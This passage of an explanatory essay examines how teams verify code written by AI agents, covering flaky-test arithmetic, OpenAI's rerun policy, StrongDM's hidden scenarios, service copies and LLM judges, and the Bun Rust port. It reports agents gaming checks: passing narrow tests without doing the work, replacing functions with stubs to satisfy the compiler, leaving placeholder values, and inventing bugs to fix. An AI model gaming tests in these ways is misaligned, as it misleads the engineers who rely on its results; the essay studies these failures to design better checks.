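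His main reason is that faulty code has a hard time passing an end-to-end test, because the whole feature has to work. A unit test may be based on the agent's own misunderstanding of the task. An end-to-end test also gives the agent a clear target, since "make this test pass" is more definite than "build this feature". When the test fails, it can provide a screenshot and show which step went wrong.

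*The Testing Pyramid in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the testing company QA.tech, argues that teams can now run more tests of the whole application because agents make these tests stable and easy to write and maintain. An agent can work from a description such as "buy a shirt with a discount code" and find the button even if a designer has moved it, so it doesn't need a script that breaks whenever the screen changes.

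There is good evidence that agents have made end-to-end tests easy to write. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that the developer had Claude write 154 of them in the three weeks after launching a small social app, covering everything from logging in to a tournament system. As the title indicates, the tests still missed something important. The evidence that agents also make these tests stable is weaker. QA.tech, which sells agents that run them, publishes no rate of false failures. It names one customer whose agents now cover 20 user journeys, including interactive maps that the customer's scripts had handled badly.

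An agent's flexibility can also hide a fault. If the order button only works after a reload, an agent told to buy a shirt may reload the page, complete the purchase and report success. A fixed script would correctly fail at the button.

The time and money needed to run these tests haven't fallen as much as the effort needed to write them. Suppose the checkout has four settings, such as country and payment method, with five options each, making 625 combinations. At 30 seconds each, end-to-end tests of all of them would take more than five hours on one machine, while unit tests at five milliseconds each would take about three seconds. QA.tech quotes a customer who says that not everything can be tested end to end, and it agrees that unit tests are the right place to check for rounding and date errors. Another customer points out that a scripted click costs less than asking an AI what to click.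 QA.tech accepts this for simple, stable journeys but argues that scripts cost more to maintain over the years.

Which kind of test makes faults easier to find is less clear than either side suggests. Osmani contrasts a detailed end-to-end report with a unit test that prints only "Timeout after 30s", but few unit tests fail that way. A failing unit test for the shop's discount would show that the function `total` returned 5000 instead of 4500, which is hard to improve on. An end-to-end report that the order button stayed disabled identifies the step that failed, but the cause could be in the page, the pricing service or the connection between them. OpenAI's agents can narrow these down with logs and traces, so the old objection to end-to-end tests is weaker for a team that has built such an environment.

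How hard a test is to fool also depends on what it checks. The end-to-end test would have caught the shop's €7,200 charge only if it had checked the recorded charge as well as the screen.

In practice the two sides recommend similar suites. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Verification*, concedes that end-to-end tests are slower and flakier than unit tests and advises a small set of valuable ones. QA.tech recommends a small regular suite for the journeys that must never break, such as signing up and paying, plus tests that agents generate for whatever a pull request has changed. Cohn's pyramid also had a few end-to-end tests at the top, but teams now use them differently. An agent can run an end-to-end test many times while it works and treat the result as its goal, whereas a team in 2009 was more likely to run one before a release.

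### The arithmetic of flaky tests

Even rare false failures add up in a large suite. Take 200 end-to-end tests that each fail wrongly in 0.5% of runs, perhaps because a machine was slow. If the failures are independent, the chance that a sound change passes all of them is:

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

With 200 tests that each fail wrongly 0.5% of the time, 63% of correct changes fail on their first run. QA.tech gets nearly the same result with 100 tests that fail wrongly 1% of the time, since both suites average one false alarm per run. With only 20 tests at 0.5%, a correct change would pass about 90% of the time, which is a good argument for Osmani's small set. Cutting the false failure rate of each of the 200 tests to 0.05% would have the same effect.

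With the original 200 tests, a failed run is only weak evidence that a change is faulty. Suppose one change in 20 has a fault that shows in 30% of runs. Such a change fails its first run 74% of the time, compared with 63% for a sound one, so a failed run raises the probability of a real fault only from 5% to about 6%. Someone would have to check which test failed to learn more.

The usual remedy is to rerun the failed tests and accept a pass. With three tries in all, a correct change is blocked only if some test fails wrongly all three times, which would happen to about one change in 40,000. Rerunning the whole suite instead would block about one correct change in four, because none of the three runs would be completely clean.

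Reruns also let real faults through. The chance that a fault showing in 30% of runs gets at least one pass in three tries is:

1 − 0.3³ ≈ 0.97

A single run would have caught this fault 30% of the time, but three tries catch it less than 3% of the time. The test still catches a fault that appears on every run, because all three tries fail. It can miss intermittent faults, which often depend on timing. In the shop, for example, the order button might fail only when the discounted total arrives before the page has finished loading. If that happens to three in ten customers, they can't buy anything, but the test will almost always pass.

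After a test fails, a team could learn more from reruns by running it ten more times and counting the failures. A test that fails wrongly 0.5% of the time would fail at least once more in about 5% of these series, while a fault that appears in 30% of runs would show up again in about 97% of them. This doesn't help when the fault doesn't appear on the first run, but it keeps the team from dismissing a real fault because one rerun passed.

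In practice, test failures aren't fully independent. An overloaded machine may make a dozen tests fail together. The failures are then concentrated in fewer runs, so more than 37% of sound changes pass the first time. An immediate rerun on the same machine is also less likely to help.

### Why OpenAI reruns tests and blocks few merges

OpenAI's team keeps few blocking gates and often reruns flaky tests instead of holding up the merge. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He doesn't say how many tests the team has or how often they fail on sound code. If the team used the invented suite above, about 44 of its 70 pull requests a week would fail their first run even if all 70 were sound. Investigating those failures by hand would take up much of a small team's week.

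Waiting also makes a change harder to merge, because other agents go on editing the same code. If an intermittent fault is merged instead, some of the product's few hundred internal users will run into it and report it, and Codex can fix it. For an internal beta, this seems like a reasonable tradeoff.

Lopopolo says that the policy would be irresponsible for a team with low throughput. But throughput matters less than how much harm a fault does after release. Stripe merges over 1,000 pull requests a week from its agents alone, far more than OpenAI's team. Yet merging better code alone won't correct a wrong charge to a customer's card, and lost data may be impossible to recover.

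Osmani also warns that flaky tests train an agent to rerun the test instead of fixing the code. A team that routinely reruns failed tests encourages the same habit. OpenAI's agents could do better, because they can restart the application, repeat the user's path ten times and read the trace of each failure. That would take machine time but little of the engineers' attention.

### Fridays, and the years ahead

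A merge can also make the code worse without breaking anything. Codex copies the patterns it finds in the repository, both good and poor, so the poor ones spread. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", and they couldn't keep up with the agents.

They then wrote down their preferences as rules. One is that agents should use shared helper code instead of writing their own. Background agents regularly search for code that breaks the rules, grade the quality of each part of the product and open small pull requests to tidy it. A person can review most of these in less than a minute, after which they merge automatically.

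Ordinary tests can't do this job because duplicated code can pass them. If an agent writes a fifth function for rounding prices, the function may be correct and pass every test. But when the rounding rule changes, the next agent may update only four of the five. Jenn Cooper, chief technology officer of the software company Forestwalk, argues that tests only confirm that code does what it did before (reported in Pike, 2026, *Test Coverage Won't Save You*). In her view, unit tests at best keep small pieces of code consistent, and at worst make it harder to improve the coherence of the whole codebase, which is what agents handle least well.

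Broader automated checks can help, and Pike is impressed so far by the ones Cooper describes. But checks such as OpenAI's rules about which layers may depend on which others catch only the kinds of disorder someone has thought to forbid. OpenAI's engineers noticed much of the disorder in their code while cleaning it up by hand on Fridays, and a team that reads less code has fewer chances to notice new kinds. According to InfoQ, nobody on the Claude Code team keeps a complete mental model of its codebase any more. Lopopolo, writing when OpenAI's product was five months old, says the team doesn't yet know how well a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over years.

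## StrongDM: test scenarios hidden from the agent and copies of outside services

StrongDM sells software that controls who can reach a company's databases and servers. On 14 July 2025, three of its engineers formed a team whose rules barred people from writing or reviewing code. OpenAI's team, which started about six weeks later, also banned handwritten code but left human review optional.

The three were Jay Taylor, Navan Chauhan and Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) explains why they began when they did. Until late 2024, an AI model that worked on a program for a long time piled up errors until the program stopped working. With the version of Anthropic's Claude released in October 2024, McCarthy saw long runs start to make programs more correct instead. At first, the team banned handwritten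 code only on a hunch, to see how far they could get.

StrongDM's team didn't get far until it added tests, and then its agents sometimes passed narrow tests without doing the intended work. In response, the team wrote descriptions of users' tasks that the agents can't see and built working copies of the outside services its software connects to. McCarthy calls this arrangement a software factory. Larson (2026), in *Trying the Software factory pattern*, tentatively traces the term's current use in AI to McCarthy's post.

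### Scenarios kept outside the codebase

McCarthy uses the word "scenario" for a user's task described from start to finish. For example, a scenario for access software might be that a new employee in finance signs in, asks in Slack for the budget spreadsheet, and can open it once a manager approves, but can't open the payroll spreadsheet. The software runs, and an AI model judges whether the result would satisfy the user.

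The team often stores these scenarios outside the codebase, and McCarthy compares them to the data that researchers hold out when they train a model. A model trained on 10,000 labelled photos can get all of them right by memorising the labels. Researchers therefore test the model on another 1,000 photos that they kept out of training, which gives a fair estimate of how it will do on new photos. Similarly, an agent can't shape its code to fit a scenario it has never read. It also can't edit the scenario to match the code, as it could with a test stored in the codebase.

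The programmer Simon Willison visited StrongDM's AI team in October 2025. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026), he compares test scenarios hidden from the agent to an outside team of testers, which is expensive but very effective. He traces the team's approach to Cem Kaner's 2003 work on scenario testing.

Unlike ordinary held-out data, StrongDM's held-out scenarios also determine when the work is finished. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the agents keep working until the scenarios pass and stay passing. Researchers who kept retraining a model until it did well on the 1,000 held-out photos would fit it to those photos, and its score would be too high. StrongDM's agents also get feedback between rounds. If the feedback is that the new employee could open the payroll spreadsheet, the agents learn a good part of the hidden scenario.

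Researchers deal with this by keeping another set of data that they use only once, at the end. A software team could do the same with some of its scenarios, but McCarthy doesn't mention a second set.

A scenario drafted by a model gives less protection than one written by a person, since the model may misread the specification in the same way as the coding agent. StrongDM says that people define what the system should do and which scenarios it must handle. McCarthy's post shows a screen for curating "synthetic" scenarios, which suggests that a model drafts some of them and people then choose and edit.

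### The satisfaction measure

Much of the team's software has AI models inside it, so the same request can produce different results each time, and a single pass or failure is weak evidence of whether the software works. The team instead measures what it calls satisfaction, the share of all observed runs, across all scenarios, that probably satisfy the user.

Suppose the team runs 20 scenarios 50 times each, and the judging model accepts 940 of the 1,000 runs:

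940 ÷ (20 × 50) = 94%

Every scenario may have succeeded in 47 of its 50 runs. Or 19 of the scenarios may have succeeded in 939 of their 950 runs, almost 99%, while the last one succeeded once in 50. If that scenario was about closing a former employee's account, the software nearly always leaves the account open, and the score is still 94%. McCarthy describes only the overall share, but a separate score for each scenario, with a minimum for each, would expose the problem.

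Rare failures are harder to see. If a scenario fails in one run out of 100, the chance that 50 runs all succeed is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

With 500 runs the chance falls below 1%, which is one reason to run scenarios in very large numbers.

The score also depends on the judging model, which makes mistakes of its own. Let t be the true share of satisfactory runs, r the share of good runs that the judge wrongly rejects, and f the share of bad runs that it wrongly accepts. Then:

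measured satisfaction = t × (1 − r) + (1 − t) × f

If a judge accepts every good run and half of the bad ones, a measured 94% means that 88% of runs were good. In 1,000 runs, 120 would be bad and the judge would reject 60 of them. If the judge instead rejects 5% of good runs and accepts 5% of bad ones, the same 94% means that about 98.9% of runs were good, and about 49 of the 60 rejected runs were fine. Agents would then spend most of their effort correcting software that already worked.

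A team can estimate both error rates by having people grade a sample of the runs. The sample has to include runs that the judge accepted, because those runs contain the faults it missed. McCarthy gives neither rate for StrongDM's judge.

The formula also treats all scenarios alike, but a judge's mistakes may be concentrated in one. If the judge applies the wrong rule for what should happen to a former employee's account, it may accept all 50 faulty runs. The scenario then scores 100%, and neither more runs nor a separate score for each scenario would reveal the error.

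### Copies of Okta, Slack and Google's office tools

StrongDM's team needed to test software that works with other companies' services, so it built copies of six of them: Okta, which handles employees' sign-ins; Jira, which tracks tasks; Slack; and Google Docs, Drive and Sheets. The team calls the collection its Digital Twin Universe. Each copy imitates the service's API, the set of requests that other programs can send to it, but not the service's internal workings.

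Agents built the copies. As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent a service's full public API documentation and had it write an imitation that runs as a single program. The agent could then add a simplified version of the service's user interface.

Taylor later explained on the programmers' forum Hacker News that the team kept the copies accurate by aiming for full compatibility with the most popular public client libraries for each service. These libraries are ready-made code that developers use to communicate with the service. If a library written for the real Slack works unchanged with the copy, the copy accepts the same requests and replies in the same form. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* adds that the team also compares each copy with the live service until it stops finding differences in behaviour.

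With these copies, the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour. The real services limit how many requests a customer may send, may charge for them, and may block an account whose activity looks like an attack, but the copies have none of these restrictions. The team can also replay a scenario under the same conditions, which makes a failure easier to study. Willison's screenshot of the Slack copy shows simulated employees, who were about to need access to other simulated systems, joining within seconds of each other and introducing themselves.

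The copies also let the team test how the software handles failures that would be dangerous on a live service. Suppose Okta stops responding while the software is closing the accounts of 500 former employees. The team can't make Okta fail on demand, and a trial with real accounts could leave some of those people with access. With a copy, the team can cut the connection after the 250th account and see whether the software finishes the job when the connection returns.

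These tests can mislead if the copy behaves differently from the real service. The mock that hid the online shop's €7,200 charge was a small example. Suppose the real service leaves a removed user signed in for up to an hour, while the copy signs the user out at once. The scenario passes, but customers get software that can leave removed users with access for up to an hour. The copy might also reject a request that the real service would accept. The scenario would then fail, and the agents would change working code to suit the copy.

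The team's checks reduce this risk but don't remove it. Comparing a copy with the live service finds only the differences that somebody tests for, and client libraries are better for checking the form of a reply than for checking what happens an hour later. The services also change, and *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (Chauhan, 2026) lists a copy's slow drift from the real service as one way such a factory can fail. Repeating the comparison regularly would catch much of the drift, but StrongDM's description doesn't mention a schedule.

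The copy also differs from the real Slack in having no request limits. Software that sends far too many requests will work with the copy, but the real Slack will start rejecting them. To catch this, the team would have to build the limit into the copy for at least some scenarios.

### Similar models build, copy and judge

AI models write StrongDM's code, build the copies of outside services it runs against and judge the results. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) calls this circular, for much the same reason that paddo objects to Claude reviewing Claude's code.

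*Building Attractor*, a Hacker News discussion of the team's work, includes an example of how this could go wrong. Suppose a feature must be unavailable in certain countries. The coding agent has the software read the user's country from a label that the user's own program attaches to each request. The testing agent tries several labels, finds that the software allows and refuses the right ones, and reports success. But anyone can get around the restriction by sending a different label.

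Another participant replied that a testing agent uses the running product and sees what happens, so it has evidence that a model reading the code lacks. That's true, and OpenAI gives its agents a running copy of the application for the same reason. But the reply doesn't address the country example, in which the agent used the product and still tried the wrong thing. When pressed, the participant conceded that they had no empirical proof that an agent's end-to-end checks do better than its ordinary tests.

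The objection is weakest against the copies, because they can be checked against the live services and client libraries, which the team's agents didn't write. It's also weaker where a person wrote the scenario, because someone who knows the business might add a user who lies about their country. It's strongest against the judging model, because if that model shares a mistake with the coding agent, only people who grade a sample of its verdicts would notice.

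paddo's comparison of Claude and Gemini suggests that a judge from a different company might share fewer of those mistakes. Chauhan does recommend a system that can switch between companies' models, but the purpose is to give each piece of work to the model that does it best.

### A product that guards access

Willison remarks that security software is the last thing one would expect a team to build from unreviewed AI code. According to Delinea's *Why We're Acquiring StrongDM*, StrongDM's product can decide, as each database query runs, which tables and rows a person or agent may see. A fault in it could show confidential records to the wrong person, and reverting the code would not undo the disclosure.

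The satisfaction measure also fits access software badly. If the software mistakenly lets an employee open the payroll spreadsheet, the employee probably won't be dissatisfied. The scenarios therefore have to include users the software should refuse, and the judge has to assess the results from the employer's point of view. StrongDM lists "adversarial use" among the materials it gives its agents, so the team has considered attackers, but it doesn't describe any scenarios in which the software should refuse someone.

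It isn't clear how much of what StrongDM sells came from the factory. The software that Willison saw helped manage permissions across several connected services. StrongDM's *Factory* says that its agents generate production code, and lists StrongDM ID, an identity platform that handles sign-ins, among the team's products. But Chauhan recalls that when the team presented its methods to the company's other engineers, their first question was always whether the methods would work on the main codebase. That suggests the factory hadn't produced most of StrongDM's existing product.

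### Who answers for code that nobody read

The larger concern in the Stanford Law School article is accountability. If an access system fails because of a subtle error that nobody saw, it's unclear whether the three engineers, the AI model's supplier or the company that sold the product is liable. The article argues that existing legal frameworks assume somebody looked at the work.

Disclosure is a problem too. A seller could truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote the software, that other agents tested it against copies of the customer's services, and that the satisfaction score was high enough. The customer couldn't do much with this information, because no industry standard defines a sufficient score and no audit method covers software made this way. The contract wouldn't help either, because sellers still use the disclaimers they used when engineers reviewed every line.

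The article suggests that a confident seller could offer a new kind of warranty, tied to satisfaction scores, the range of scenarios and the accuracy of the copies. It says nobody has done this yet, partly because insurers have no category for such software and investors would see the warranty as extra liability. Another difficulty, shown by the earlier example of a 94% score, is that if the warranty promised only an overall score, a seller could meet it with software that almost never closed a former employee's account.

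The article overstates part of its case when it says that no human wrote the tests. StrongDM says people define the scenarios, and the article itself describes people curating them.

StrongDM's side has partly replied. Chauhan writes that engineers are "still on the hook for what ships", but one layer further up. Osmani (2026), in *Human Judgment Doesn't Leave the Software Factory, It Relocates*, likewise offers a guide to building a factory "that still has an owner". Yubico (2026), which makes hardware security keys, announced a joint system with StrongDM's new parent company to prove that a verified person authorised what an agent did. This proof would help establish who was responsible, but a person can authorise a change without knowing it contains a fault.

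The article ends with the concern that when the software fails, nobody will know why, because people will have lost the skill to read code. The team could replay the failure against its copies of outside services and have an agent look for the cause. But the team would then depend on the agent's explanation, with few ways to check it without reading the code.

### A thousand dollars a day

McCarthy suggests that a software factory has room for improvement if it spends less than $1,000 per engineer per day on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. With 20 working days a month, that comes to $20,000 a month per engineer, or $720,000 a year for a team of three.

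Willison says the methods would be far less interesting at that price, because a company would need very profitable products to pay for them. A $200 monthly plan is enough for him, though he doesn't run a swarm of testers around the clock. In *Building Attractor*, one participant compares the yearly cost per engineer with a new graduate's total pay at a large technology company, and argues that most junior developers do no better than Claude.

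Repeated testing could account for much of the money. If each run in the earlier example cost a hypothetical 10 cents for the simulated user and the judge, the 1,000 runs would cost $100, and ten rounds in a day would use up one engineer's $1,000. That $1,000 is McCarthy's target, not a record of what the team spent. Chauhan argues that output should be measured in validated changes, not lines of code, but neither Chauhan nor McCarthy says how many validated changes the team produced, so outsiders can't calculate the cost per change.

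### What the team has shown, and what became of it

Neither McCarthy's post nor Chauhan's guide gives a satisfaction score, a count of defects or a record of failures in production. The best public evidence is the code the team released in February 2026, which includes CXDB, a program of about 32,000 lines that stores agents' conversations and tool output.

A programmer in *Building Attractor* read parts of CXDB for a few minutes and listed several likely faults. The code silently ignored many errors, including some that probably mattered. It handled some other errors by searching for words in the error message, so rewording a message could change the program's behaviour. One function was 800 lines long. The programmer didn't know CXDB well enough to be sure that any of this was a bug. Another participant noticed that CXDB's instructions referred to a ready-to-run package that didn't exist.

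A team member thanked the reader and said that agents would go over the code to see which of the problems they could find. The team member added that human experts can still generally beat the models, though the gap seems to be shrinking. A few minutes of reading had produced a useful list of things to check, which is some evidence against banning human review completely.

The team released its coding agent, Attractor, as a detailed specification with no code, for other people to give to their own agents. One participant gave it to Claude and got a working agent, which then built a better toy weather app than Claude had built alone, though this is only one person's experience. The same person was struck that the specification ran to 6,000 to 7,000 lines, because they usually gave an agent a page or less.

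By May 2026, Chauhan was recommending a less strict design than the February rules. It lets obvious changes through automatically and holds risky ones for a person. Each pull request comes with before-and-after evidence of the fix, like Codex's two videos, and a note on anything still uncertain. A person can then review what the change does without reading every line. The agent may also stop and report that no change is needed, because an agent told to fix a bug that doesn't exist will often invent one and fix that. Chauhan still insists that the agent writing the code must not control the check on it.

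StrongDM agreed to a sale before the team published its methods. Delinea (2026), another access-security company, completed the purchase on 5 March for an undisclosed sum. N47's *The builder's new superpower* (2026), an investor's article from later that month, describes McCarthy as StrongDM's chief technology officer. According to an undated speaker page on the conference site Sched, he has since left that post and is now founder and chief executive of Diffusion, which builds software factories for "high-consequence settings".

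## Bun: an old test suite as the standard for a million-line rewrite

StrongDM's team had to describe what its new software should do before the software could be tested. Jarred Sumner could skip most of that work in May 2026 because his agents were rewriting an existing program, Bun, which already had thousands of test files. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Sumner wrote its first version in a language called Zig, and it had grown to 535,496 lines, not counting comments. He used Claude to translate it into Rust in 11 days, and the merged change added just over a million lines.

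Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works for Anthropic and did much of the port with a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model. The fullest account of the port therefore comes from a company that sells the AI tool used for it.

### Why Sumner gave up on Zig

Many of Bun's bugs came from mishandled memory. A program requests memory from the operating system and should return it, or free it, exactly once. If it fails to free memory, that memory leaks and the program's memory use keeps growing. If it frees the same memory twice, or uses it after freeing it, it can crash or corrupt data.

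Zig leaves memory management to the programmer. Rust's compiler works out which part of the program owns each piece of memory, adds the code that frees it, and rejects code that would use it afterward. Programmers can relax these checks inside blocks marked `unsafe`, which they need to call libraries written in C.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year to port it by hand, with no time for other bugs or new features. He says they would never have done it and would instead have kept fixing memory bugs one at a time.

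### Tests that depend on neither language

Bun's tests are in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with added type labels, which Bun can run directly. A simple one might check that Bun reads a settings file correctly:

```
expect(Bun.TOML.parse("port = 80")).toEqual({ port: 80 })
```

This line doesn't depend on whether the code behind `parse` is Zig or Rust, so the agents could run it unchanged on the new version. If the tests had been Zig programs that called Bun's internal functions, the agents would have had to translate them too, and could have made the same mistake in both the code and its test.

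On one version of Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests in 4,174 files. They run about 1.39 million assertions, each comparing a result with an expected value. On Windows, they run about a million. These totals count every time an assertion runs, so one line inside a loop can add thousands.

The command that runs the tests, `bun test`, is part of Bun, so the agents had rewritten the tool that reported their results. A fault in it could have made broken code appear to pass. The new version reported hundreds of failures at first, so it wasn't passing everything. Before merging, Sumner also checked by hand that the tests were running. He says the port skipped or deleted none of them.

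Sumner doesn't mention any rule against editing the tests. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, because the Zig version ran out of working memory at that depth. The Rust version used less memory and read the file successfully, so the test failed. Barr and colleagues would call this test an incomplete oracle, since it rejected correct behaviour. It did so because a suite used this way specifies what the old program did, including its limits. Someone must have changed either the test or the program before the merge, but Sumner doesn't say which.

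### From 16,000 compiler errors to six platforms

Sumner began by talking with Claude for about three hours, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then went through the code and recorded how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, Sumner started the agents on all 1,448.

Within two minutes, agents sharing a folder were undoing one another's unsaved work. Sumner banned the commands that caused this and divided the job among four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

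The compiler was the first automatic check. It reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided up and fixed. Because they had been told to get the code to compile, some agents replaced functions that had errors with stubs, placeholders that don't do the work. The compiler couldn't catch these, because an empty function can be valid Rust. The agents also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the shortcuts stopped a few hours later.

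The next step was a smoke test, `bun --version`, which only prints the version number. At first the program wouldn't build, and then it crashed on startup. Once it could start, the agents moved on to single commands, such as `bun build`, which packages a project's files. Each crash produced a record of where the program had stopped, which an agent used to look for the cause.

Once `bun test` worked, the agents could run the real tests, about 100 randomly chosen files at a time. Some of these tests open as many network connections as the machine allows, write gigabytes to disk or start 10,000 processes. Sumner limited the memory and processor time the tests could use, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

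The port went to CI only after that. CI ran the suite on macOS, Linux and Windows, each on two kinds of processor. At first 972 test files failed, nearly a quarter of the total. Two days later only 23 failed, and a day and a half after that every test passed on Linux. Windows took almost another day. Platforms kept switching between passing and failing until 14 May, when all six passed and Sumner merged the port. He doesn't say how many of the late failures came from flaky tests.

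The quickest checks came first, as they do at Stripe, but Sumner did not impose Stripe's limit of two CI rounds. The same loop ran at every stage: one agent proposed a fix for a failure, two reviewed it and another applied their corrections. Sumner watched the output, and when a mistake recurred, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself.

### A fault that compiled cleanly

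The reviewing agents were also Claude, but each worked in a separate session. They received the change without the first agent's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong and find out how. Sumner compares this to the usual practice among people, where someone other than the author reviews a change because authors want their own work merged.

One fault they caught was in the code that closes a pipe, the channel through which Bun reads another program's output. The new code handed the pipe to a C library called libuv, which finishes closing it a moment later and then frees its memory. But Rust automatically frees memory when the code that owns it ends, so it would already have freed the pipe. libuv would have used the freed memory and then freed it again.

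The code compiled because Rust's compiler can't check what a C library does with memory it receives. A test could also have missed the fault, since freed memory often keeps its old contents for a while and the program may carry on normally. The fault came from the automatic cleanup that Sumner wanted from Rust, and the fix was a single call that stopped the cleanup from freeing the pipe's memory.

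### The regressions that got through

By July, the team knew of 19 regressions (new faults in things that used to work), all of which it has fixed. The port had passed every test before it was merged, so the suite had evidently missed them.

Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but do different things. Here is one in simplified form:

```
assert(add_file(page) == expected);         // Zig
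debug_assert!(add_file(page) == expected);  // Rust
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check its position. Zig runs the line in every version of the program, but Rust removes the whole line from release builds, the faster versions meant for users, so the file is never added. In Bun, this sometimes stopped a web page under development from updating after a programmer edited it. Debug builds, which programmers use while they work, behaved correctly.

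Another regression involved UTF-16, a text format that mostly uses two bytes per character. If a file had an odd byte left over at the end, the Zig version ignored it, while the Rust version crashed. A third regression involved Bun's list of long filenames. An agent had set the size of each block in the list to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, but this was never done. The limit fell from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272, which some real projects exceed. A test would have needed an enormous project to reveal the problem. A reviewer could have found it by reading the comment, but it remained after two agents had reviewed every line.

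Some of the new code also lacks Rust's full protection. About 27,000 of the 780,000 lines are inside `unsafe` blocks, though most of these blocks are a single line. Sumner expects the number to fall as the team tidies the code.

Since the merge, the team has also begun fuzzing all of Bun's parsers, which read code and settings files. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, mainly to find crashes. After 100 billion runs, it had led to about 15 pull requests, which people review.

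### Andrew Kelley's objection

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, thinks the tests were too weak to justify the merge. Sumner had complained of many bugs in the Zig code, all of which the same test suite had missed. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should expect that suite to catch the bugs in "1 million lines of unreviewed slop".

Kelley has grievances against Bun, since relations between the two projects had broken down and Bun had stopped donating $60,000 a year to Zig's foundation. But his objection doesn't depend on them, and Bun's own figures support it. Sumner says the Rust version fixes 128 bugs that are still present in Bun's last Zig release. The tests missed those bugs in the old code and would probably miss new ones in the same places.

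However, a port only has to do what the old version did, which is an easier standard than being free of bugs. An old bug that survives the translation leaves users no worse off. The suite can catch a regression as long as it covers the feature that broke, even if it missed earlier bugs in Bun.

The Rust compiler also checked the code. Many of the old bugs were memory faults, and the compiler rejects most of those outside `unsafe` blocks. It catches faults that the tests tended to miss, which is the favourable case in the formula from Littlewood and colleagues. The unfavourable case is code that looks alike in the two languages but behaves differently. The compiler accepts it, an agent comparing the old and new files finds that they match, and the tests may never exercise the difference.

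Two agents reviewed every line, and Sumner read many of the lines alongside the Zig originals, so calling the code "unreviewed" is only partly fair. But no person could have read all million lines in 11 days, which would have meant reading about 92,000 a day.

Others defended Sumner's method. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) points to the written guide, the trial run, the reviewing agents and the sequence of checks, and calls the result engineering, not vibe coding. Willison (2026) likewise found the work "extremely sophisticated". A careful method should produce fewer faults, but it can't show how many are left. Sumner allowed for this by merging the port when he was confident enough to commit Bun to Rust, but not yet confident enough to release it.

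Kelley also argues that teams get rid of bugs mainly by spending engineering time on them, whatever the language. He says, for example, that the work to shrink Bun's executable had nothing to do with Rust. Comparing the last Zig release with the new version can't isolate the effect of Rust either, because the team kept improving Bun after the port.

### After the merge

Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June. Sumner says Claude Code now starts 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) described a check that showed Bun 1.4.0, the Rust version, inside Claude Code in July. This is good evidence that the port works under heavy use, but only for the parts of Bun that Claude Code needs. For example, the fault that stopped web pages from updating affected people building websites with Bun.

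Other users could try the port only as a canary, an early version for people willing to report problems. Lockwood (2026) pointed out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that by 27 July, more than ten weeks after the merge, Bun still hadn't put out a numbered release. Before that, it hadn't gone even a month without one since 2022. The number of open pull requests from Bun's bot had nearly doubled in 18 days, from 1,277 to 2,475. Lockwood estimates that CI would need 86 days to check them all one after another, though it can check several at once.

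Sumner puts the cost of the port at about $165,000, based on what Anthropic charges customers for tokens. This excludes the CI machines and the work Anthropic's staff and agents have done since the merge. Lockwood suggests that if the work had continued at $10,000 a day, the total would have approached $800,000 by late July, but the daily figure is a guess.

### Running the old and new versions side by side

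A fixed test suite covers only the cases that someone thought to write down. Differential testing gives the old and new versions of a program the same inputs and compares their outputs. The old version supplies the expected outputs, so nobody has to work them out in advance.

Suppose the online shop ports its discount function to another language, after fixing the comparison at €50. The old code drops any fraction of a cent, but the agent's version rounds to the nearest cent:

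| Basket (cents) | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|
| 4000 | 4000 | 4000 |
| 5000 | 4500 | 4500 |
| 8000 | 7200 | 7200 |
| 7343 | 6608 | 6609 |

If the shop's tests use only the baskets in the first three rows, the new code passes. A differential test could try thousands of random baskets. About half of those over €50 would give a different total, so testing ten baskets over €50 would almost certainly expose the change.

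Rarer differences take more inputs to find. If the versions disagree on one input in 10,000, the chance of finding a disagreement is about 10% with 1,000 random inputs and over 99% with 50,000. That holds only if the generator can produce inputs that expose the difference. A differential test of Bun could have found the UTF-16 crash only if some of the test's files ended in an odd byte. It would have found the filename limit only with a project of more than 270,272 long filenames. Sumner doesn't describe running both versions of Bun on the same generated inputs.

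Matching outputs can also both be wrong. If the shop's old function still had the `>` fault, a port that copied it would charge full price at exactly €50 and pass the test, while a port that corrected it would fail. Some outputs differ for harmless reasons, such as the time of day or the order in which network replies arrive, and the test has to ignore those differences.

*Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes a smaller port, done in February 2026, that was checked with differential testing. Kling, who founded the Ladybird web browser, used hundreds of small prompts to direct Claude Code and Codex, and in two weeks moved part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to about 25,000 lines of Rust. The engine turns a script into compact instructions, called bytecode, before running it. Kling required the new code to produce bytecode that was byte-for-byte identical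 to the old code's.

The port passed 52,898 tests from test262, the standard test suite for JavaScript engines, and 12,461 of Ladybird's own. Kling then browsed the web with both versions running at once and compared their output for every script on every page he visited. Those scripts were realistic inputs that nobody had written as tests. Ladybird (2026) has kept the comparison as an optional setting for developers, along with another that switches back to the C++ version.

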